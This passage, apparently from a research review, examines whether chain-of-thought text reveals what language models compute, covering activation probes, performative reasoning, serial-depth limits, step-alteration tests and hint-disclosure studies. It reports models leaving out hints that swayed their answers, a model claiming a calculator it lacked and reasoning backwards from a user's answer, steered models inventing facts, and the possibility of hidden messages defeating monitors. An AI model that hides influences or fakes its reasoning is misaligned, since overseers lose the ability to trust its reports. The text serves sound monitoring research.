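| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
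|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap nearly vanishes for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS it shrinks by only about half. Even when the gap is near zero, the activations may reveal more than the text, because a probe with a constant lead over the monitor would also score zero. The probe and the forced answer did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond. Part of their lead may arise because the monitor was instructed to be cautious about naming an answer. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they are unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger on the easier set.

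The two sets differ in more than difficulty, but Boppana and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and varied the model. They tested four smaller models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on MMLU-Redux. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole chain of thought, was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The smaller models also showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor in the first half of their reasoning. The same question can therefore prompt performative reasoning in a large model and genuine reasoning in a small one. The probes for the 14-billion and 32-billion models failed at many layers, perhaps because the probes' training was unstable, so the trend is only rough.

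### Backtracking and stopping early

A model that writes "wait, let me reconsider" may be changing its mind or only appearing to. Boppana and colleagues had the text monitor mark each step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These chains had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

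The claim in the paper's abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts a lot seems too strong for a difference of about a factor of two. The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU-Redux tended to follow a shift in the probe's confidence, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the order sometimes reversed. An expression of doubt is therefore some evidence that the model is undecided, but not a reliable sign of when it changes its mind.

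If the answer is settled, an operator can stop the model and skip the remaining text. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. So even on hard questions, the model can produce a good part of its text after the answer is settled.

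### A failed probe or an unfinished answer

The GPQA-Diamond results come from probes trained only on MMLU-Redux, so they test easy-to-hard generalization. Over the whole chain of thought, the transferred probe correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer 67.77% of the time. Tuning it on about 20 GPQA-Diamond questions raised this to 67.78%. For GPT-OSS, tuning raised accuracy from 50.74% to 50.95%.

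The tuning was probably too weak to show that the probe trained on easy questions had already extracted everything there was to find. Boppana and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, and in their own search for good settings, probes trained from scratch on MMLU-Redux at that rate never did better than guessing. Tuning on 20 questions may therefore have hardly changed the probe. A probe trained on many hard questions would give a much better estimate of the most a probe could extract, but GPQA-Diamond is too small to provide them.

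Without that ceiling, low accuracy early in a hard question could mean either that the probe is missing an answer that is there or that the model hasn't worked one out yet. Forced answering helps distinguish these cases because it uses the model's own later layers instead of a probe trained on other questions. If the forced answer matches the eventual answer and the probe's prediction doesn't, the probe has probably failed. If neither matches, the model probably hasn't worked out the answer yet.

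When DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning about GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe and the forced answer both missed the eventual answer about 40% of the time. Two independent guesses among four options would both miss 56% of the time, so the methods found some early signal even on these questions. When they disagreed, the forced answer was right only slightly more often, which suggests that the probe wasn't missing much. This is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose forced answers also did better than the probe when the two disagreed. Boppana and colleagues think poor transfer from MMLU-Redux may be the reason.

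Forced answering also has weaknesses. Interrupting a model puts it in a situation unlike its training, and for the smallest distilled models the probe was far more accurate than the forced answer. The extra text may also push a model to commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept deliberating, a limitation that Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their own version of the method in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. A wrong forced answer is therefore only moderate evidence that the model has no answer to report.

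The design of the probe matters at least as much as the difficulty of the question. On MMLU-Redux, a linear probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer only 31.85% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the attention probe reached 87.98%. A researcher using only the linear probe would have concluded that the answer was missing even on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues think the answer isn't available at every token, so a probe has to find the few tokens that carry it.

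A flexible probe might instead work out answers by itself. To rule this out, an attention probe was trained on random labels, and it performed at chance. But random labels contain no information about the answers to new questions, so that probe would have failed even if a flexible probe could work out answers by itself. The high accuracy of early forced answers is better evidence that the model itself can already produce the answer.

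### The same pattern on other tasks

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an answer that doesn't exist yet. In one of its twelve tasks, models had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5 until the model had counted nearly all the digits, and then 0.97. Since the probe worked well at the end, it wasn't broken at the beginning. The models also did little better than guessing when they had to answer without reasoning.

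On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues did find an early signal, but it was less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to respond without reasoning. They interpret the signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden plan. They had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever this signal gave a high-confidence prediction, which happened on 12.4% of MMLU questions and 1.2% of GPQA questions, with almost no loss in accuracy.

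Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked only at the last token before the reasoning starts. In five smaller models answering yes-or-no questions, a simple difference of averages predicted the answers with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which fits the idea that the models work out those answers as they write. However, reasoning didn't improve Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on logical deduction at all, even though its AUROC there was only 0.69. A low AUROC before the reasoning starts therefore doesn't show that the reasoning will improve accuracy.

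Simple linear methods failed for Boppana and colleagues but succeed here, probably because here they only have to work at one fixed position and choose between two answers.

Scalena and colleagues find that difficulty matters less. They made models answer after every sentence of a chain of thought and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS-20B, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model seemed to settle on its answer suddenly. This happened 43% to 68% of the way through, depending on the dataset, compared with 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. The timing varied more between models than between easier and harder datasets.

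This conflicts less with Boppana and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and performative reasoning should be most common on those questions. They therefore compared only questions that need some reasoning.

They also trained probes to detect whether a model had settled on an answer, regardless of what the answer was. They then applied probes trained on MATH-500 to harder competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. The probes detected that the model had settled either when it happened or within a couple of sentences afterward in 69% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They fired too early in up to 21% of cases. Probes for whether a model has settled may transfer to hard questions more easily than probes for the answer itself, though their labels came from forced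 answers and share the weaknesses of that method.

### Reading the next candidate instead of the answer

When a model weighs several options in writing, its activations just before it names an option must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to find the final answer might pick up this information instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes at the same position, one to predict the option the model names next and one to predict its final answer.

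Their main task is a set of synthetic puzzles with several symmetrical candidates. They picked the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and only used cases where it had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with only 0.221. Guessing would give 0.234 and 0.186, so the difference between the two probes, after subtracting what guessing achieves, is

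(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with a difference of 0.575. To test whether the answer probe was sensitive enough, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 0.317. A real signal of that strength and form would therefore have noticeably raised the probe's accuracy, but the model could still encode its answer in another form.

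In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The probe had evidently detected a signal that affects which candidate the model names next, rather than the model's decision.

Han and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce the early readings on MMLU-Redux, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe's accuracy was 29.4%, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter, and they had only 670 usable questions. They note that they used a smaller model and that their probe covered only a 64-token window. The window seems the likelier cause, because Boppana and colleagues' probe averaged 64% on the same 7-billion-parameter model when it was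 given the whole chain.

Han and colleagues then found a counterexample to their own main result. With a probe that could read the whole chain, Qwen3-8B's final answers to MMLU questions were much easier to detect than the next option it would mention. Accuracy was 0.63 above the baseline for the final answer and 0.23 above it for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was 0.40 above the baseline. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiments, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. They rightly don't treat those probes' failure as evidence that the information is absent.

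This objection therefore doesn't undermine the early readings on easy questions, which come before the model is about to write any option. It matters more in the middle of a hard question, when the model is comparing options and a jump in a probe's confidence might only mean that the model is about to discuss a different one. A simple way to check is to use a second probe that predicts which option the model will discuss next.

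### Decisions to use a tool

Monitors often need to predict an action instead of an answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Therefore I am. I Think* whether a model has already decided to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calendar, before it starts reasoning. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests in which only some requests called for a tool.

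The AUROC at the last token before the reasoning was above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the model may have changed its answer in up to a fifth of cases.

A request that no tool can serve looks different from one with an obvious tool, so the probes might have detected features of the request instead of the model's decision. One of the two sets also combines unsolvable requests from one collection with simple, solvable ones from another. A probe could therefore separate them by detecting which collection each request came from, as in the study by Sahoo and colleagues.

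To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs. They subtracted the average activation before reasoning that led to no tool call from the average before reasoning that led to one, and added or subtracted a multiple of the result. At the strongest settings, this reversed the decision in the following shares of 100 test cases:

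| Model and requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. When steering did reverse a decision, the reasoning text usually supported the new one. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song and the only tool could set the volume, the model normally responded that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action. Two language models judged the reasoning for Qwen3-4B's induced tool calls on When2Call. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls, and in 53 of those they found invented facts or intentions that supported the call.

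This is good evidence that the direction influences the decision, but weaker evidence that the decision comes before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues found the direction in activations from before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned than when it didn't (62% against 29% for induced calls on When2Call), so steering may work partly through the reasoning it writes.

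Other work supports the basic finding. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict tool calls in nearly every model tested and that steering can reverse them. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a single direction to adjust how often a model calls tools.

However, some choices between two actions become readable later. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, its decision became readable only during the reasoning. In a version trained to decide without reasoning, the decision was readable as soon as the prompt ended. Researchers also can't always use a readable signal to control the model's answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic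 Computation in Language Models*, could detect the carried digits of an addition in a model's activations, but swapping activations between problems never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts.

### What activations add on easy and hard questions

On easy questions, a monitor that reads activations can predict the model's answer while the model still appears to be weighing the options in its text. The monitor may also be able to block an action before the model has written any justification for it. But predicting an answer doesn't show whether it is right. When Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. People can usually check easy answers anyway, so the main benefit is speed.

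On hard questions, the probe's head start over the text shrinks, and for DeepSeek-R1 it almost disappears. An operator who reads only the text therefore loses less by not having a probe, at least for learning the final answer. A probe could still help tell whether the model has settled on an answer, if its confidence stays accurate. DeepSeek-R1's probe stayed well calibrated on GPQA-Diamond, but GPT-OSS's became overconfident. With a confidence threshold chosen on easy questions, the GPT-OSS probe could indicate a settled answer too soon.

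Which questions count as hard will also change. If larger models hold more answers from the start, as the MMLU-Redux results suggest, a stronger model may reason performatively about questions that DeepSeek-R1 had to work through. Researchers separately test whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer by altering it, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Almost all of these probes looked for a final answer or a single yes-or-no decision. A model that hasn't yet solved a hard problem could already have decided to use a certain tool or to mislead its reader, and a probe for the answer would not reveal that decision.

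## Whether hard problems force reasoning into the written text

The probe's head start is smaller on hard questions, possibly because the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. If so, text monitors would work best on the problems where people struggle most to label training data for a probe. This explanation seems largely right for long calculations, but even a model that needs its written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

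### The argument, premise by premise

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formal version of an argument that other safety researchers had made informally. It rests on four premises:

1. One pass through a transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, however much it does in parallel.
2. Some problems need more sequential steps than that.
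3. The model can carry a result from its last layers back to its first ones only by writing a token and reading it back in.
4. People can understand what the tokens mean.

The third premise follows from the transformer's architecture. During a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back to a lower layer.

The second premise concerns sequence rather than the amount of work. A network can add a thousand numbers in about ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. It can't always shorten a calculation this way if each step depends on the previous result. Under widely believed conjectures, there is no such shortcut for some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step, such as planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes.

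"Hard" in this argument therefore means needing many steps in sequence. A question that stumps most people isn't hard in this sense if the model has memorised the answer.

### Opaque serial depth

To make the first premise precise, one could count layers, but it is unclear what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network's calculation down into a circuit of elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. The depth of the function f that a network computes is then

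Depth(f) = the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes f

"Reasonably sized" means no larger than a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this limit, a giant table of every possible input and its output could count as a shallow circuit.

Suppose a neuron multiplies four inputs by four weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The multiplications happen in parallel and count as one step, the sum takes two rounds of pairwise addition, and the last operation takes one more step, so the depth is four.

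Opaque serial depth is the largest number of sequential steps in any calculation between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so this is the depth of a single forward pass.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, the bounds are 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for the 4-billion, 8,754 for the 12-billion and 11,662 for the 27-billion. For the largest, the formula is

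11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps. The bound also grows slowly with size, since the largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

These steps are single additions and multiplications, so 11,662 of them may amount to very few of what a person would call reasoning steps. The figure is also only an upper limit on what the model could do, and is weak evidence of how much sequential work it has learned to do in one pass.

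Changes to the architecture can raise the limit enormously. In this table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of coordinates in an activation, and K is the number of hidden reasoning steps:

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L · (log T + log D) | Each token is readable |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | Activations pass from token to token |
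| Transformer with a hidden chain of thought | K · L · (log T + log D) | Activations replace the written tokens |
| Model with unreadable long-term memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Stored results can feed further hidden work |
| Text diffusion model with readable drafts | Same as one pass | Each draft is readable |

If a model the size of the largest Gemma 3 fed its activations back in for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, it could perform up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence without producing anything readable.

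Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compare dense models with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their automatic calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with about 11 billion active parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. However, their mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, which may explain much of the difference.

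The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because there is no formal definition of a readable token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and looking at what training rewarded. A model that learned to predict human writing will tend to use words in their ordinary senses, but training that rewards only correct answers does less to encourage this. A model could in principle also learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text. The argument from serial depth therefore shows that long reasoning must pass through the tokens, but it doesn't show that anyone will understand it.

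### What a transformer cannot do without its chain

In September 2026, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved related results about accuracy. They call a circuit shallow if its depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. A single pass through a transformer is shallow in this sense, and so is any fixed number of passes. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

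ceiling = the highest probability, over shallow circuits C, that C(x) = y(x)

where x is a random input and y(x) is its correct answer. If the ceiling is below 1, the task is serial. Their three theorems hold for any transformer, however it was trained:

- **Necessity:** If someone replaces the chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler words, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.
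- **Depth:** No shallow process can imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. If a model is right 90% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 30%, the imitator's chains must differ from the model's by at least 0.6 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.
- **Locality:** Once the chain is complete, a shallow circuit can work out the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does.

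The necessity theorem implies that a probe reading a model's activations before the chain of thought begins can't predict the correct answers to a serial task more accurately than the ceiling allows, because the probe is itself a shallow process. Better labels or a better probe wouldn't help, because the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

He and colleagues tested the theorems on a task that amounts to tracking an object through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation. The object has 60 possible orientations, and on long sequences no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were always right, even for 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

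The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't set a limit for a particular model on a particular problem. The experiments give some idea of that limit. Without a chain of thought, a two-layer transformer could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer one about 30, and an eight-layer one about 110. Large language models have dozens of layers, so depth alone might permit a great deal of hidden calculation.

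But large models that were not trained for this task do far worse. Given the same problem in words, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters never got more than 3% right without a chain, even with only four rotations. With its full chain, the largest got 62% right. In practice, then, models may need to write down calculations much easier than those the theory says they must. This helps monitors for now, but further training could change it.

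Removing the chain of thought also greatly reduces accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, where the ceiling is unknown. Replacing it with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points in four open reasoning models. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems.

With only part of its chain of thought, the model got the right answer about as often as that part already stated it. Given the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems right, and the correct answer appeared in 38% of the shortened chains. Shuffling the sentences of a full chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Removing the chain therefore shows that the model needed to write something, but not that every step mattered.

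### Changing one step and making the model continue

Altering a step is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on it. Written reasoning is load-bearing if changing it changes the final answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7 in a sum, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

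The model could ignore the change, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer, which they call error propagation. They used three collections of problems: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the rate of error propagation, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
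| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on tasks where the model was less accurate. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Jia and Mu originally changed only numbers in GSM8K and only wording in the other two datasets, so they ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Misleading wording in GSM8K caused errors in only 6.5% of cases, so the low rate there wasn't due to the kind of change. Altered numbers caused errors in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BBH, but in 3.9% on GSM8K. The size of the numerical change made little difference.

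They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. This probably overstates how well they isolated difficulty, because their four difficulty levels are groups of tasks, and any other difference between the groups also counts as difficulty. The kind of change also mattered a lot in multistep arithmetic, where misleading wording caused errors in only 18.6% of cases.

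The comparison within MMLU is cleaner, as Jia and Mu acknowledge, because all the questions have four options and received the same kinds of change. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts, and tended to be higher in subjects where Gemma was less accurate.

Human annotators also disagreed with some of the labels. In a random sample, they found error propagation in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BBH cases. Under the original labels, the BBH figure for the same sample was 44%, mainly because automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong. Error propagation therefore still increases with difficulty, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

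The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, showed a much weaker pattern. Its error rates were low everywhere, and it was slightly more likely to follow errors on GSM8K than on MMLU. Jia and Mu think that reasoning training taught it to check its work. But they altered the solution it writes after its main reasoning, when it may already have chosen an answer. They also kept only DeepSeek solutions with at least four steps, which left out many easy MMLU questions.

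The experiment used only questions that the model first answered correctly, 7,691 out of 11,390 for Gemma, so it can't show what written reasoning does on problems the model can't solve. This selection may also have picked out BBH questions that the model only just got right, where almost any change to the text could make the answer wrong. Continuations that ended in errors reused more of the inserted words than those that carried on as if nothing had changed, which is some evidence against this explanation of the errors.

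A low rate of error propagation doesn't necessarily mean that the text was decorative, because the model may have redone the calculation in writing. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed that opportunity. They also altered a step and deleted the rest, but then measured the model's preference for the right answer immediately:

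loss = 100 × (m_clean − m_altered) / |m_clean|

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. If m falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the average loss was above 96%, but the model followed only 12.4% of errors when Jia and Mu let it keep writing. Deleting the later steps, rather than the error itself, may have caused part of the loss. The comparison still suggests that Llama needed written reasoning on GSM8K but could often recover from one bad step.

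Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of problems correctly on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. When Ye and colleagues corrupted the models' chains of thought, Gemma's margin for the right answer grew by about half, while Llama's fell by 84%. So one model can rely on its written reasoning for problems that another solves without relying on it. The samples were small, with about 100 correctly answered problems per task.

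### Needing the text and still leaving things out

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, its chain of thought should mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models, using 300 MMLU questions and all of GPQA-Diamond. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, while others were presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

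The design follows *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues. When a hint changed a model's answer in that paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher than in the earlier paper, at 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the scoring was more lenient.

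The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the scoring method. For hints from the professor, a method that accepted a mere mention of the professor counted 97.3% of chains as disclosing the hint. A stricter method, which required the chain to show that the model had relied on the professor, counted only 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of independent reasoning, which would mislead a reader about why it chose that answer.

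Young's disclosure rates combine the MMLU and GPQA questions, so they don't directly show whether disclosure changes with difficulty. Comparing models is an indirect test, since the same questions are harder for weaker models. With each kind of hint weighted equally, the six most accurate models disclosed hints 67% of the time on average, and the six least accurate 57%. This comparison gives no sign that models disclose more when they find the questions harder, though the two groups differ in many ways besides accuracy.

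Comparing disclosure on easy and hard questions would also require correcting for answers that switch to the hinted option by chance. Suppose a hint causes 20 answers to switch in a set of hard questions, and another 30 answers change only because the prompt is different. With three other options, about 10 of those 30 will land on the hinted one. A model that disclosed the hint in all 20 cases where it mattered would then appear to disclose it in only 20 of 30 cases, or 67%. Answers to hard questions are probably less stable, so measured disclosure could fall with difficulty even if models disclosed real influences equally often.

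The argument from serial depth doesn't predict that models will disclose hints. Copying a suggested letter or favouring one option takes few sequential steps, so a model can do it in a single forward pass, without written reasoning. The model might need hundreds of written steps to analyse a chemistry problem, while the hint affects which options it seriously considers without being mentioned in the text. He and colleagues similarly note that none of their theorems requires the chain of thought to be faithful or even readable.

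Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, argue that researchers often mistake an incomplete account of a model's reasoning for an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so writing it as a single line of text inevitably loses detail. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when given a larger reasoning budget, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

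This is a reasonable defence of the chains as explanations, but it is weaker when the chains are used for oversight. If a chain omits an attacker's instruction that influenced the answer, a monitor reading the chain will miss that influence even if everything in the chain is true.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than as a story about how the model reached its answer. This fits the evidence well. A scratchpad should contain the intermediate results that the model needs later, but it need not contain influences that the model can apply without writing them down.

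The complexity of the hint also matters. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that models often follow simple hints without disclosing them but rarely follow complex ones. However, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) that monitoring could fail even when the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer.

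### A calculation that the model made up

When a problem is too hard for a model even with written steps, the steps may not describe any real calculation. The clearest example comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The study used circuit tracing, which estimates which internal features contribute to each word a model writes.

The model easily found the square root of 0.64, and tracing showed that it took the square root of 64, as its text implied. It could not directly compute the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, although their method could have missed one.

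In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new answer. On the square root problem, the model kept the correct result whatever answer the user suggested.

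A monitor reading the text would see an ordinary calculation in both cases. It could catch the false cosine by checking the arithmetic, but only when someone can do the calculation independently. The activations contained evidence that the model had used the user's answer. This example shows that such evidence can exist, but it doesn't show that a monitor could find it routinely, because the researchers already suspected what they would find.

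### Decorative, load-bearing or invented

These findings suggest that reasoning text has no effect on the answer when the model already has it, helps produce the answer when the problem is within the model's reach, and may be made up when the problem is beyond it. This simple account is useful but needs two corrections.

Whether a model needs its written reasoning should depend on how well it does without that reasoning, not on how well it does with it. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by accuracy with reasoning, which makes GSM8K look easy. Llama solves many GSM8K problems, but it seems to need the text to do so. Gemma apparently doesn't need the text on PrOntoQA. This version of the account also fits the finding that answers on MMLU-Redux are readable early.

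A model's answer can also depend on text that the model made up. Claude 3.5 Haiku made up the value 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to get its answer. If someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.4, the model might well have answered 2. Altering the text shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the text came from a real calculation. To find that out, researchers have to look at the activations or vary something in the prompt, such as the user's suggested answer.

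There is also little evidence about problems that are beyond a model's reach. Jia and Mu, like Ye and colleagues, excluded questions the model got wrong, and the cosine case is a single example in one model. Models can also invent facts when the task is easy. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B into making an unsuitable tool call in response to a simple request, the model invented facts to justify the call.

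A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the relevant information. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B got every bracket-matching problem wrong, yet a probe on its activations could identify how deeply the brackets were nested with 82% accuracy. Probes may therefore be worth trying on some problems that a model seems unable to solve.

As models improve, they can solve more problems without written reasoning. Among the models that He and colleagues tested on MATH-500, accuracy without a chain of thought ranged from 13% to 33%, and the largest model scored highest. On the extra problems it solved, that model could write misleading reasoning without harming its accuracy. Better models will also solve problems that earlier models couldn't, and may need long chains of thought to do so. A developer who relies on reading the text should therefore measure each new model's accuracy without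 written reasoning on the tasks that matter. These include any harmful tasks that the monitor is supposed to catch, since a model that can do them in a single pass doesn't have to write anything down.

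## Whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones

Someone who can label only easy questions has the same problem whether they want to train a model to answer hard questions or a probe to check the answers. Researchers have studied training models to answer questions in more depth, and their results seem to conflict. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples helped a model with hard questions almost as much as training on hard examples did. Kordi and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and that training sometimes did harm.

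### How much of the benefit easy examples provide

Hase and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, on four question sets: ARC (school science), high-school and college science and mathematics from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts), and GSM8K. They used seven measures of difficulty, though no set had all seven. Six reflect what people might find hard: school grade, expert rating, required cognitive skill, number of reasoning steps, question length, and answer length. The seventh is how badly a group of smaller models predicts the answer.

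They supplied training examples in three ways. They put up to ten solved examples in the prompt, fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 160 examples, or left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, also with 160 examples. To compare easy examples with hard ones, they defined the Supervision Gap Recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

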